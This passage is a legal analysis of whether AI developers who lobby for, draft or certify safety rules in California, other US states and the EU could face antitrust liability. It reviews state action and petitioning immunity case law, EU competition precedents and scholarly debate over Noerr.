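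The remaining method is private certification. The state sets a goal, such as acceptable safety, and private bodies check whether a company has met it. Whoever designs the checks has great influence over what the goal means in practice.

### California's private verifiers

California's SB 813 began as a strong version of private certification. As drafted in 2025, it would have let the Attorney General designate private organisations, for renewable three-year terms, to set their own safety requirements, certify AI models and withdraw certificates from models that fell short. Developers would have had civil immunity for harm caused by a certified model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025). Another version, summarised in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026), gave developers only a presumption that they had taken reasonable care, which an injured person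 could rebut.

Either benefit would have made a certificate commercially valuable. Insurers would have had good reason to ask for one, and a developer whose methods the certifiers rejected would have faced more legal risk than its competitors.

By June 2026 the bill instead proposed a seven-member state commission to write standards for auditors. Two seats would have gone to businesses that develop or deploy AI, one with more than 100 workers and one with fewer. The Chamber of Commerce objected that the bill left unclear whether the standards would be advice or "de facto regulatory benchmarks", and whether the commission would have to follow the state's normal rule-making procedure.

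Newsom signed a much weaker version on 9 September 2026. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), drops the commission. A state agency must decide by 1 January 2028 how to designate "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. Each applicant proposes its own benchmarks and methods. A developer may pay its verifier at market rates, but the payment may not depend on the result.

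No developer has to hire a verifier. In a lawsuit over harm caused by AI, an audit under a standard identified by the agency is relevant but not conclusive. The agency must state on its website that publishing its criteria does not endorse any model. The most interesting clause for antitrust requires the working groups that will advise the agency to include "engineers from AI companies that are competitors".

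As of July 2026, Illinois had the only US law requiring third-party AI audits, according to the law firm DLA Piper (2026). Fathom (2026), which sponsored SB 813, announced that Virginia's governor had signed a law in April ordering a study of independent verification, and that Connecticut's legislature had passed a voluntary pilot programme.

US Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan published the Great American AI Act on 4 June as a discussion draft, which has no legal force. It would make large developers retain a federally licensed verifier twice a year. According to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*, if a system broke the rules or posed an imminent threat, the verifier would notify the US Attorney General and the attorneys general of participating states, who could go to court.

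### Raisins, wine and liquor

State action immunity dates from the U.S. Supreme Court's decision in *Parker v. Brown* (1943). Raisin prices had crashed after the First World War, and California tried to raise farm prices with a 1933 statute (Gillman, Graber and Whittington, *Parker v. Brown*, 2013 supplement to their constitutional law textbook). The statute let local cooperatives develop marketing policies for the raisin crop, but a state commission had to hold public hearings and approve them. The Court held that the programme did not violate the Sherman Act, because the Act forbids restraints of trade by private parties and the state had adopted and enforced this one. But it added that a state cannot protect companies merely by authorising them to break the Act or declaring their conduct lawful.

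The U.S. Supreme Court turned that warning into a test in *California Retail Liquor Dealers Assn. v. Midcal Aluminum, Inc.* (1980) (*Midcal*). California made wine producers and wholesalers file prices with the state and punished wholesalers that sold for less. Officials charged Midcal, a distributor, with selling 27 cases of Gallo wine below the required price. Midcal asked a state court to block the whole pricing system.

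The Supreme Court held that a restraint is immune only if the state has clearly articulated it as policy and actively supervises that policy. California met the first requirement because its statute plainly allowed producers to control resale prices. It failed the second because it enforced the prices but did not set them, review whether they were reasonable, or monitor the market. Justice Lewis Powell wrote that the state could not cast a "gauzy cloak of state involvement" over private price fixing.

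New York tried a more complicated system. Liquor shops had to charge at least 112% of the bottle price that their wholesaler had filed with the state. But shops usually bought by the case, and wholesalers could cut the case price without lowering the bottle price. If a wholesaler filed a bottle price of $10 and sold cases at $8 a bottle, the shop had to charge at least $11.20, a 40% markup. Wholesalers advertised these guaranteed markups to shops.

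In June 1981 a shop called 324 Liquor sold two bottles to state investigators for 18% more than it had paid. The price was below the legal minimum, so the state suspended the shop's licence for ten days and the shop forfeited a $1,000 bond. The shop argued that the pricing law violated the Sherman Act, and the U.S. Supreme Court agreed in *324 Liquor Corp. v. Duffy* (1987). State officials could grant exceptions, and legislators often considered changing the system, but neither exerted significant control over prices.

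Powell suggested in a footnote that New York might have been immune if it had required a 12% markup on what shops actually paid. The state would have set the markup itself, whereas the law it passed applied the state's percentage to a price the wholesalers chose. A safety statute has the same weakness if it gives legal force to whatever the industry decides.

New York also argued that nobody had made the kind of agreement that section 1 requires. Powell answered that when a state gives private companies some regulatory power, a plaintiff may challenge the result as a "hybrid" restraint, which mixes public and private decisions. The shop therefore did not have to prove that the wholesalers had conspired.

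### When the regulators are competitors

Plaintiffs have tried to defeat state action immunity by alleging that officials conspired with a company. The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Omni*, the billboard case, as it did for petitioning immunity. It did not want judges and juries deciding whether a government decision had served the public, since almost all regulation helps some people and hurts others.

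A city is not a state, so Columbia needed state authority to suppress competition through its billboard ordinances. The Court held that South Carolina's general zoning laws gave it this authority because limits on competition were a foreseeable result of zoning. The Court later applied this foreseeability test more strictly in *FTC v. Phoebe Putney Health System* (2013), holding that a general power to buy hospitals did not authorise a public hospital authority to create a monopoly.

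The Court next considered a public body made up mostly of competitors. In *North Carolina State Board of Dental Examiners v. FTC* (2015), six of the board's eight members were practising dentists, elected by other dentists. Beauty salons and mall kiosks had begun whitening teeth at lower prices, and dentists complained. State law did not mention whitening, but the board sent at least 47 letters ordering providers and suppliers to stop, and non-dentists left the market.

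The Court held, six to three, that even a board with official status needs active supervision if a controlling number of its decision-makers are active participants in the market it regulates. Justice Anthony Kennedy wrote that the supervisor must examine the substance of a decision as well as the procedure, and must have the power to veto or change it. Having that power without using it does not count as supervision. The supervisor also may not be a market participant.

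Justice Samuel Alito dissented, arguing that North Carolina had created the board by statute and was entitled to choose dentists to run it. He also complained that the majority had not explained what a "controlling number" was. A minority might control a board if the other members always deferred to it. Even so, the ruling means that AI developers cannot gain immunity simply by having a state give their industry committee an official name.

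### What each immunity protects

In *Omni*, Justice Scalia described the two immunities as "two faces of the same coin". State action immunity protects government decisions, and petitioning immunity protects the people who ask for them. Together they covered Columbia's ordinances and the billboard company's lobbying, because the city had written the rules itself.

When a law leaves part of a decision to companies, petitioning immunity covers lobbying for that power but not using it. A company that uses the power needs state action immunity for its own conduct, so it must meet both *Midcal* requirements.

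### Five developers define a consensus

Suppose that a state requires large developers, "in accordance with industry-consensus best practices", to prevent their models from helping people make biological weapons, and that five developers jointly lobbied for this wording. The law would be stricter than SB 53, because developers would have to follow the practices and not just describe their approach to them.

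Two months after the law passes, their safety chiefs meet and announce the consensus that every powerful model must run on its developer's own servers, behind a filter that blocks dangerous requests. A sixth developer lets customers download its models and run them on their own computers. It removes dangerous biology from its training data instead of filtering requests. The announcement rules out its method, and customers cancel $40 million of orders.

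The five are immune for lobbying, even if they asked for vague wording because they expected to fill it in themselves. The sixth developer also cannot base an antitrust claim on the legislature's decision to pass the law.

The meeting is different because the five settled the matter among themselves, much as the steel companies did through their votes in *Allied Tube*, and did not ask any official for anything. The five might still argue that the statute caused the cancellations, since nothing else made the consensus binding.

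That argument has some support. In the tank-lining case, the Ninth Circuit attributed the plaintiff's losses to fire chiefs' decisions, even where the chiefs had relied on a private code. In the law school case, the Third Circuit found no delegation because each state kept the final say. If the state's attorney general studied the sixth developer's method and decided it did not satisfy the statute, the five could call this an independent government decision. They could add that their announcement was only evidence of a consensus, and that a judge was free to reject that evidence.

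The argument is much weaker if nobody in government made a decision. Suppose customers cancelled the day after the announcement because they assumed the five had settled what the law meant. The five would then have set the rule and the state would have supplied the penalty, as the wholesalers and the state did in *Duffy*. A court could reasonably treat this as a mixed restraint and require the five to satisfy *Midcal*. No court has decided such a case about an AI safety law, and a judge who followed the Ninth Circuit closely might disagree.

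### Would they meet the two requirements?

The five would say that the legislature clearly authorised their meeting, because an industry cannot reach a consensus unless companies talk to each other. They could also cite *Omni* to argue that any consensus foreseeably excludes some methods.

The sixth developer has the better argument on this wording. Companies can reach a consensus through published research, separate decisions or an open standards process, so a reference to consensus does not clearly authorise five competitors to exclude another. After *Phoebe Putney*, a court would probably want a stronger sign that the legislature had accepted the loss of competition.

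The same argument would be even harder to make under SB 53, because a developer would struggle to find in the statute a clear policy of letting competitors restrain trade. California's legislature listed competition among the things that greater transparency could advance, and the act does not relieve anyone of duties under other laws.

The five also fail the second requirement because no official reviewed their definition. The attorney general's power to penalise companies that ignored the definition would not be enough, since California punished discounters in *Midcal* and still failed the requirement because it did not supervise the prices. The legislature's power to amend the law would not be enough either, because the Supreme Court rejected that kind of occasional review in *Duffy*.

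Without immunity, the five developers could still win under the rule of reason. They could point to evidence that the filters worked and that users could easily restore dangerous abilities to downloaded models. Their case would be weaker if they had refused to test the sixth developer's method or had chosen the rule because only they could meet it.

If the state fined the sixth developer for ignoring the consensus, the developer might challenge the statute itself under the Sherman Act, as 324 Liquor did. This would probably fail. Both liquor cases involved control of resale prices, which courts then condemned automatically. In *Rice v. Norman Williams Co.* (1982), the Supreme Court held that a state law is not invalid on its face if the conduct it permits would come under the rule of reason. Most safety standards come under that rule, so the developer would do better to sue its competitors.

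### What supervision would change

Now suppose the legislature had expressly authorised developers to agree on mandatory safeguards, even if their agreement excluded some products, and had required an agency to approve each safeguard. The five submit their filter rule. The agency publishes it, hears from the sixth developer and has independent scientists test both methods. It finds that filtering the training data works nearly as well for less capable models, so it limits the rule to the most capable ones and explains its decision in writing.

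The five companies would then have a strong claim to state action immunity for following the approved rule. The legislature would have accepted the loss of competition, and an official with no stake in the market would have examined the substance of the agreement and changed it. Their claim would be just as strong if the agency had examined the substance and approved the rule unchanged. But if the agency approved it after a 15-minute meeting, with no evidence about the excluded method, that might not count as supervision. The companies could also still face antitrust liability for anything they agreed to do before approval.

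They could also avoid needing this immunity by submitting their text to the agency only as a proposal and remaining free to use other methods until the agency acted. But the process would be slower, and the agency might choose the sixth developer's method.

In the working groups under SB 813, engineers from competing companies could advise the agency on its criteria for verifiers. They would be petitioning, and the agency would make the decision. If the engineers also agree among themselves that their companies will accept reports only from verifiers that require a certain filter, that agreement is private, and no clause in SB 813 authorises it.

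The verifiers would have trouble claiming immunity for their own standards. The agency will see a verifier's proposed methods in its application and may later suspend the verifier, which could amount to supervision if officials examine the methods closely. But the legislature did not express a policy of excluding uncertified models. If insurers cover only models that pass a particular verifier's test, the insurers and the verifier have made that choice without the statute requiring it. A verifier that acts independently is unlikely to violate section 1 anyway. But if the largest developers chose a verifier's test by vote, they would be exposed to a claim like the one in *Allied Tube*.

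The abandoned state commission would have been easier to defend because AI businesses would have held only two of its seven seats. That does not look like a controlling number, so the commission might not have needed outside supervision. It would still have needed clear authority from the legislature to restrict competition. A trade association that wants its members on such a body therefore has a reason to keep them from holding a controlling number of seats.

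State action immunity would not help developers under the federal draft, because the immunity rests on respect for the states and the draft would be federal law. Developers that made joint rules through federally licensed verifiers would need Congress to exempt them expressly from the antitrust laws or a court to find an implied exemption in the new statute, which courts rarely do.

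## What protects companies that seek EU rules?

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 places general duties on many of the same developers as the US state laws. The details come from a code of practice, which the European Commission published in July 2025, and from technical standards that private bodies write. Developers have contributed to both. If an excluded rival sued over their involvement, US courts might not extend petitioning immunity to lobbying in Europe, and EU competition law has no doctrine of that name.

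### The Code of Practice

Under the Act, a company whose general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" must test and secure the model, reduce its risks and report serious incidents. The Act presumes that a model poses such a risk if its training took more than 10^25 computing operations, a tenth of the threshold in California, New York and Illinois. The Act does not specify which tests to run or how much risk is too much, but the Code of Practice addresses both.

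The Commission, the EU's executive, appointed outsiders to lead the drafting. The chairs of the safety chapter describe themselves as "independent AI experts with experience in industry, academia, and policymaking" in a statement reproduced by the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI. Nearly 1,000 stakeholders took part, including model developers, academics, member states and civil society groups, according to the law blog Technology's Legal Edge. Developers commented on the drafts and had their own workshops with the chairs, but did not vote on the text.

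The European Commission's *Third Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, contained 16 commitments for models with systemic risk. The final safety chapter has ten. Some developers had wanted a lighter code, but the lower count does not show whether they caused the change, since the code's chairs may have merged some commitments.

The chapter follows the basic design of the developers' frameworks, with safeguards tied to defined levels of risk, protection for model weights and, in many cases, outside evaluators. But the chairs also departed from the companies' practices. They require every signatory to assess four risks, including harmful manipulation of people, although OpenAI had stopped tracking persuasion as a risk in its own framework in April 2025. Signatories must also send their frameworks and reports on their models to the AI Office, the part of the Commission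 that supervises these models.

By September 2026, 21 companies had signed the whole Code, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. Elon Musk's xAI had signed only the safety chapter. Meta refused to sign in July 2025, saying the Code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

Signing the Code is voluntary. The Commission and a board of member states' representatives have confirmed that the Code is an adequate way to show compliance, so signatories can rely on it. Companies that don't sign have to prove compliance by other means, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* explains. The AI Office could begin enforcing these duties for new models in August 2026 and can do so for older ones from 2027, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available*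 (2025). Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

### Harmonised standards

The Act lets developers rely on the Code only until a harmonised standard covers the same duties. The Commission requests such a standard from a European standards body and, if satisfied with the result, lists it in the EU's Official Journal. A company that follows the listed standard is then presumed to comply with the duties it covers, a presumption that following the Code does not provide.

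CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, are writing the AI standards through a joint committee. Engineers from AI companies can help draft the text as experts sent by the national bodies, and they can sit on the national committees that decide each country's position. Only the national bodies formally vote on the finished standard, and larger countries' votes count for more.

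Most of this work concerns high-risk AI systems, such as software that sorts job applicants, and it has run late. The EU postponed the rules for these systems in a package of amendments called the Digital Omnibus, partly so that companies would have the standards before their duties begin, as Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved* explains. The package took effect on 27 July 2026, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*. The rules for standalone high-risk systems, originally due in August 2026, now apply from 2 December 2027. Those for high-risk AI built into products such as medical devices apply from 2 August 2028. The Omnibus also gave the AI Office a larger role in enforcement, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026).

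### Does US immunity reach Brussels?

A developer that lobbies the Commission could face a US antitrust suit if the resulting rule hurt a rival's American business. The two leading decisions, both from oil disputes, conflict on whether petitioning immunity covers lobbying abroad.

Occidental Petroleum had a concession from Umm al Qaywayn, a small Gulf state, to drill near the island of Abu Musa. It alleged that a competitor, Buttes Gas & Oil, had induced neighbouring Sharjah and Iran to claim the same waters. In *Occidental Petroleum Corp. v. Buttes Gas & Oil Co.* (1971), a federal trial judge in California held that petitioning immunity did not cover the alleged conduct. He thought the constitutional right to petition "the Government" had little if any application to foreign governments. *Noerr* also rested on lawmakers' need to hear from their constituents in a representative democracy,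 and he saw nothing comparable in persuading Middle Eastern states.

Buttes still won, because the judge dismissed the case under the act of state doctrine, which stops US courts from ruling on the validity of a foreign government's official acts in its own territory. The appeals court upheld the dismissal on that ground alone, so it never reviewed the judge's view of the immunity.

The other dispute began when Libya nationalised an oil concession belonging to the Texas oilman Nelson Bunker Hunt and his brothers in 1973. The Hunts warned buyers around the world that the oil was still theirs. They also joined 21 lawsuits that BP, their former partner in the field, had brought to claim the oil. Coastal States, which had contracted to buy the oil, lost sales and bank credit and eventually gave up its purchase rights. It sued the Hunts for organising a boycott.

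In *Coastal States Marketing, Inc. v. Hunt* (1983), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that the immunity protected the defendants' lawsuits, including those abroad, and the warnings that went with them. Judge Alvin Rubin reasoned that *Noerr* limited the Sherman Act itself, so the immunity could cover conduct that the First Amendment does not protect. He saw no reason to treat conduct that was lawful in the United States as evidence of a violation just because it happened abroad. He also refused to make the immunity depend on what kind of government a company had approached.

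Rubin has the better reading of *Noerr*, because the decision interpreted the Sherman Act, not the Constitution. The California judge's objection still has some force, since an American company is not the Commission's constituent. But it is weaker in Brussels than in the Gulf, because an elected parliament helped pass the AI Act and the Commission openly invited foreign developers to comment on the Code.

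Several trial courts have followed the Fifth Circuit. In 2011, for example, a judge in northern California protected Apple's requests for injunctions in Germany and Taiwan against Luxpro, which made music players. Labaton called these rulings a "modest trend" that year, complained that the courts had given little reasoning, and advised companies not to take much comfort from them. The Supreme Court has never settled the question.

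Another 2011 ruling from the same court shows that dealing with a foreign authority is not always petitioning. Airlines had jointly sought foreign governments' approval for a fuel surcharge, and one of them claimed immunity. The judge rejected the claim because he did not regard collective rate filing as a petition, so he did not have to decide whether the immunity applied abroad.

The US Justice Department and the FTC have similarly limited their promise not to challenge genuine foreign lobbying. It does not cover shams or cases in which the immunity would not apply in the United States, and the agencies cite *Allied Tube* as an example of the latter. A company that packed the vote of a European standards body therefore could not count on the promise to protect it.

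### When can a rival sue in America?

The Sherman Act has limited reach abroad in any case. A 1982 statute exempts purely foreign commerce unless the conduct has a "direct, substantial, and reasonably foreseeable effect" on US domestic commerce, imports or a US exporter's trade. That effect must also give rise to the plaintiff's claim.

Suppose several developers unlawfully arrange for a European standard to exclude models that customers can download. A French developer loses €30 million of orders in Europe and $5 million of orders from American banks that adopt the standard for their own purchases. It could seek the $5 million under US law, but not the €30 million if that loss was independent of any effect in America. A Californian developer of downloadable models could also sue under US law over its lost exports to Europe.

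The defendants might argue that a foreign government compelled their conduct. US courts recognise this defence only in narrow circumstances. For the agencies to accept it, the government must have ordered the conduct on pain of severe penalties, and companies must generally be able to carry it out entirely within that government's territory. In the agencies' example, three governments urge their producers of a commodity to cut output together, and one of them goes on to order the cuts. Only the producers under that order have a defence. AI developers that jointly slowed down because European officials encouraged them, but did not order them, would also lack this defence.

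### What EU competition law asks instead

EU competition law applies to the conduct of "undertakings", meaning businesses and anyone else engaged in economic activity. Article 101 of the EU's main treaty bans agreements between undertakings, and decisions by their associations, that restrict competition. Article 102 bans the abuse of a dominant position. A parliament is not acting as an undertaking when it passes a law, and companies that only ask for the law have not yet restricted competition. Honest lobbying therefore gets much of the protection it has under *Noerr*, but only because it usually falls outside these bans.

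A dispute over French horse racing tested whether competition law applies when legislation affects how companies behave. In 1989 Ladbroke, a British bookmaker, complained to the Commission about the main French racing companies and the body that ran their off-course betting under a legal monopoly. The Commission rejected the complaint without first examining whether the French legislation was compatible with the treaty. Advocate General Cosmas's *Opinion* of 13 May 1997 addressed that point for the European Court of Justice. The Court held later that year that Articles 101 and 102, which then had other numbers, cover only what companies do on their own initiative. The articles do not apply if the law requires the conduct or leaves no room for competition, but companies remain responsible for their conduct if the law leaves them a choice.

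Official support did not protect French federations of farmers and slaughterers from EU competition fines. In 2001 beef prices collapsed during the second "mad cow" crisis, and farmers blockaded slaughterhouses. On 24 October, at a meeting held at the request of the Minister for Agriculture, the federations agreed to set minimum prices for certain cows and temporarily stop beef imports. The Commission warned them in writing that the agreement appeared to break the competition rules. They let the written agreement lapse but, according to the Commission, secretly continued it orally. In 2003 the Commission fined them a total of €16.68 million.

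In *FNCBV v Commission* (2006), the Court of First Instance, then the EU's lower court, upheld the finding that the agreement was unlawful. The farmers argued that the agreement was a regulatory measure, since the minister had instigated it and government action had failed to end the crisis. The court replied that it made no difference whether national authorities had known of, authorised or even encouraged the conduct, and that businesses could not substitute their own measures for inadequate public ones. However, the Commission had reduced one federation's fine by 30% because of the minister's "forceful intervention". The Court of Justice dismissed the federations' appeals in December 2008 (European Commission, 2008).

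That reasoning counts against any AI developers that agree on a slowdown because legislators have been too slow. An Irish case is even closer on the facts, because it concerned a plan to cut capacity. A 1998 study for the government and the beef industry found that Ireland had too many processors and recommended reducing their number from 20 to between four and six, with the companies that stayed compensating those that left. A task force set up by the minister reached similar conclusions, and the processors agreed on a plan along these lines. The European Court of Justice, in *Judgment of the ECJ 20.11.2008* (2008), held that the object of the arrangement was to restrict competition. The processors could still argue that its benefits met the treaty's conditions for an exemption, but the official study did not take the arrangement outside Article 101.

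EU law can also punish a company for misleading an authority. To obtain extra years of protection for its ulcer drug Losec, AstraZeneca gave patent offices in several European countries misleading information about when the drug had first received marketing approval. The Commission treated this as an abuse of a dominant position, and the Court of Justice agreed in 2012. It was enough that the statements were likely to win AstraZeneca exclusive rights it was not entitled to. The Commission did not have to prove bad faith, or that every office had believed the company.

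The Court also upheld a finding of abuse that involved no false statement. AstraZeneca had asked authorities to withdraw the approval for its Losec capsules after it switched to tablets, which made it harder for makers of generic capsules to get their own approval. Drug law allowed the request, but it was still an abuse because AstraZeneca was dominant and made it to keep competitors out, with no legitimate reason. In the United States, a genuine request like this would normally be immune, and even a lie may be immune, as in the Merck case.

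### Commenting on a draft

Commenting on a draft of the Code closely resembled lobbying, because developers were trying to persuade people who would decide for themselves. The chairs were not officials, but the Commission had appointed them and, with the member states' board, made the final assessment of their text. Developers could argue, alone or together, that the tests were too strict or too lax. A US court that followed the Fifth Circuit would probably protect them, and in the EU a shared opinion about a draft does not by itself restrict competition.

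Developers would have no protection for a side agreement on release dates made at one of the workshops, and the same is true of one made at a meeting to draft a US bill.

False comments are harder to classify. *AstraZeneca* applies only to dominant companies, and few frontier developers are clearly dominant. The case also concerned patent offices that had little discretion and granted rights based on facts the applicant supplied. The Code's chairs had to make policy choices and heard from hundreds of other participants, so a court might not extend the ruling to a misleading comment on a draft. The ruling would fit better if a dominant developer misled the AI Office about the results of a particular test so that the office would treat a rival's model as unsafe.

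### Signing the Code

A developer that signs the Code is telling the AI Office how it will comply with a rule, not asking for one, so signing looks more like the airlines' joint filing than like a petition. A US signatory might cite *Bedell*, in which the Third Circuit treated the tobacco companies' settlement with the states as petitioning. But those companies had negotiated their own deal, whereas a signatory accepts a text already open to everyone.

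Companies that sign the Code may not need immunity, because each sends its own form to the Commission and makes no promise to its competitors. If a European bank decided to buy only from signatories and dropped Meta's model, Meta would struggle to base a claim against Google on that decision. It would need evidence that the signatories had agreed to steer customers away from companies that hadn't signed.

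Such an agreement would have little protection. The law does not force developers to sign the Code, because they may prove compliance in other ways, so both the defence in *Ladbroke* and the foreign compulsion defence in US law would fail. The Commission's recommendation of the Code would not help either, given what the courts held about the French minister. It would be awkward for the Commission to fine companies for following a document it had endorsed, but a rival could instead sue in a national court and recover its actual losses, though not triple damages.

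The main risk after signing is in the Signatory Taskforce, where signatories meet to apply the Code consistently and the AI Office chairs. They may reasonably discuss what a clause means and ask the office to adopt their reading. But if the Code let each company decide whether to wait for a certain stage of testing before releasing a model, and the signatories privately agreed that they would always wait, having an official chair the taskforce would not make that agreement lawful.

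### Voting in a standards committee

Of the three activities, voting comes closest to *Allied Tube*. CEN and CENELEC are private bodies, and companies with a commercial interest help to write their standards. But national bodies cast the final votes, so a developer whose engineer drafts a clause and argues for it is like a steel company that presented evidence and left the decision to others.

The difference largely disappears inside a national committee that companies control. If three large developers fill 15 of the 25 seats on a small country's committee with their employees and vote together for a test that downloadable models cannot pass, they have taken over that country's decision much as the steel companies took over the meeting in Boston. A developer excluded by the test would still have to show that the takeover changed the European result, which would be difficult if 30 other countries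 supported the same text.

In the EU, Article 101 would apply to the developers. In its guidelines on cooperation between competitors, the Commission says that a standard normally does not restrict competition if anyone affected can take part, the procedure is transparent, nobody has to comply, and access to the standard is available on fair terms. Packing a committee would weaken the developers' claim to that protection. They could still seek an exemption by proving that the test's benefits outweighed the harm and that consumers shared in those benefits.

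The companies would also point out that the Commission had reviewed the standard and listed it in the Official Journal. This is their best argument, since the Court of Justice held in 2016 that a harmonised standard forms part of EU law. A US court might treat losses after the listing as the result of a public act, as the Ninth Circuit did with the fire chiefs' permits. But a harmonised standard remains voluntary, so a customer who insists on it is making a private choice. The listing also cannot have caused sales lost before it.

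## Should companies that write their own rules keep the immunity?

An AI developer can write a safety test that suits its own models, persuade a legislature to require it, and owe nothing to the rivals the law shuts out. Critics of petitioning immunity say it lets companies use politics to escape competition. Its defenders fear that without it, judges and juries would decide which requests to government were proper. The two sides mostly agree about companies that ask openly and honestly for a law, but disagree more about companies that deceive officials.

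### The case for overruling *Noerr*

Tim Wu, a law professor who wants the Supreme Court to overrule *Noerr*, begins by disputing Justice Black's conclusion that there was no sign Congress meant the Sherman Act to regulate politics. Wu argues that the lawmakers who wrote the antitrust laws of 1890 to 1914 worried a great deal about what monopolies did to government. Cartoonists drew Standard Oil as an octopus with its tentacles around legislatures. A 1907 federal report found that the company had used its influence to stop laws that would have let rival pipelines take land for their routes. The Sherman Act's text contains no exception for companies that seek a monopoly through government.

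In Wu's view, Black invented an immunity to avoid a hard constitutional question, and lower courts then stretched it far beyond anything the Constitution protects. In 2001, for instance, a federal judge in Louisiana let a riverboat company keep its immunity even though it was accused of bribing officials to deny its competitors a licence. Wu also relies on *Walker Process* (1965), in which the Supreme Court allowed an antitrust claim against a company accused of getting a patent by lying to the patent office. That ruling is hard to explain if the Sherman Act never applied to deceiving the government.

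Wu wants courts to ask first whether the conduct violated the antitrust laws, and then whether the First Amendment protected it anyway. He thinks the First Amendment protects a company that argues openly and truthfully for a law, even if its motive is to hurt a competitor. His example is a railroad that supports climate laws knowing they will disadvantage truckers. The First Amendment does not protect bribery, deliberate lies to an agency, or baseless filings meant to harass a rival. Wu finds front groups like the railroads' harder to classify, because hiding who is speaking is unethical but common in politics.

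This would change less for AI safety laws than the word "overrule" suggests. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 and OpenAI's testimony for the Illinois bill were open requests, so the First Amendment would probably protect both if they were truthful. A developer that knowingly gave a regulator false test results for its safety filter would lose that protection.

But Wu's approach would also burden honest companies. Petitioning immunity can end a suit early, whereas under his approach a court might first have to decide whether the companies had unreasonably restrained trade. They might lose even if their lobbying was protected speech, because Wu would let a court weigh that speech against the government's interest in preventing monopolists from corrupting politics. Three companies thinking of asking for a safety law together could not be sure in advance how a court would rule.

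### Persuading and deciding

In *Making Sense of Antitrust Petitioning Immunity*, the law professor Einer Elhauge (1992) argued that the Supreme Court's decisions can be explained by who chose the restraint on competition and whether they stood to profit from it. In his account, companies with money at stake keep their immunity when they try to persuade the people who decide, but generally lose it if they make the decision themselves.

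He reasons that society can let self-interested companies make important economic decisions because competition, which antitrust law protects, pushes them to serve their customers. Society can also trust officials with these decisions if they do not profit from the restraint on competition and are accountable to voters, directly or through whoever appointed them. If such officials choose a restraint, it does not matter that the people who asked for it were selfish. But antitrust law has to apply when companies choose the restraint themselves, because then only competition protects the public.

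*Continental Ore* (1962) shows that acting as a government's agent does not by itself give a company immunity. During the Second World War, the Canadian government appointed a company's subsidiary to buy the metal vanadium and distribute it to Canadian industry. The company allegedly used this position to keep a competitor out of Canada, and the Supreme Court denied it immunity. In *Pennington*, the TVA also bought goods for a government, but it had no financial interest in which coal companies survived, so the people who lobbied it were immune. An AI developer that a state appointed to certify its rivals' models would be in much the same position as the vanadium company.

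Elhauge's account explains *Allied Tube* well, because people who would profit from excluding plastic conduit helped decide to exclude it. Their vote was also a way to influence state law, but Elhauge answers that a single act can both restrain trade and inform the government. He argues that the act should lose immunity if it involves market behaviour, such as an agreement on prices, output or whom to deal with. The vote amounted to an agreement not to trade in plastic conduit, and the companies could have given governments the same information in words.

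The railroads' publicity in *Noerr* also drove away some of the truckers' customers directly, but it involved no agreement about how the railroads would do business. This distinction works better than the one the Court drew in the case of the Washington defence lawyers. Justice Stevens wrote there that the restraint in *Noerr* would have come from legislation, but as Elhauge points out, the truckers would have lost some goodwill even if no law had passed.

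Elhauge would also protect meetings where companies prepare a request, because rivals cannot petition together without first agreeing on what to ask for. He would deny immunity only to conduct that a court can separate from the request. If milk producers agree to ask the government for a minimum price and also agree to charge that price in the meantime, only the first agreement is immune.

Elhauge's argument is weakest in its definition of a disinterested official. In *Omni*, the billboard company had long supported the city council politically, yet he treats the council as disinterested because it had no financial stake in the restriction. That is harder to accept when AI companies and their executives put tens of millions of dollars into political campaigns. His defense is that economists can predict which groups will have the most influence, but economics alone cannot show how much they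 ought to have. The same groups can also pay for better lawyers, so moving the decision to a court would not remove their advantage. He grants that judges may be less biased than politicians, but argues that a lack of bias does not make a decision good.

### The case for leaving it broad

Elhauge also gives a strong defence of protecting even dishonest political lobbying. He thinks antitrust courts would do more harm by policing deception than by allowing it, because many political claims concern disputed facts, such as whether public safety requires a licence. If a jury could award triple damages against anyone it found deceptive, people would be afraid to speak, especially members of a large group. A doctor who campaigns for stricter licensing bears the whole burden of her effort but shares the benefits with every other doctor, so even a small risk of a lawsuit might stop her.

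Courts might also take sides, as Elhauge thinks the trial judge in *Noerr* did when he condemned only the railroads. Two juries could reach opposite verdicts on a developer's warning that downloadable models are dangerous, depending on what the jurors already thought about AI.

Justice White's worry in *Allied Tube* that lawsuits would deter useful safety advice is less persuasive for private standards. Companies that vote on those standards have faced the risk of such lawsuits since 1988. AI companies still founded the Frontier Model Forum and planned a standards authority, though the risk may have made them more guarded in ways outsiders cannot see.

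The other main argument is that governments need companies' knowledge. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) tested part of this argument by using a language model to extract the sources cited in 2,664 public comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information about AI. For comments of the same length, businesses supplied less evidence than other groups, while universities, civil society groups and government bodies supplied significantly more research and legal sources.

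This weakens the information argument only a little. A count of citations misses what companies tell officials in private, as well as unpublished facts that perhaps only the developer knows, such as how often a filter fails. The study also gives critics of the industry limited support, because Tran and colleagues found little evidence that public comments alone let companies use technical information to gain control over regulators.

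Elhauge accepts that his objections are much weaker when petitioning breaks an existing law, such as a ban on lying to an agency, because a court can then apply that law instead of inventing its own standard of political honesty. He would remove immunity for the harm such petitioning directly causes, but would hold petitioners liable for restraints the government itself imposes only in limited circumstances. Wu would go further, but both would expose a company to some antitrust risk if it illegally deceived a regulator.

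### Do AI companies want rules that burden their rivals?

Both right and left criticized the AI companies' requests for regulation in September 2026. Carney (2026), in *It's not 'regulatory capture' by the AI giants*, argued that big business doesn't need to capture regulations because it is "the father of the regulations". Noah (2026), in *There's a Right Way to Regulate AI—and a Very Wrong Way*, thought President Trump was foolish to reject regulation but did not want to leave the solution to Anthropic and OpenAI. Hanley and Rao called the request for an antitrust exemption a ruse and wanted a different structure for safety talks.

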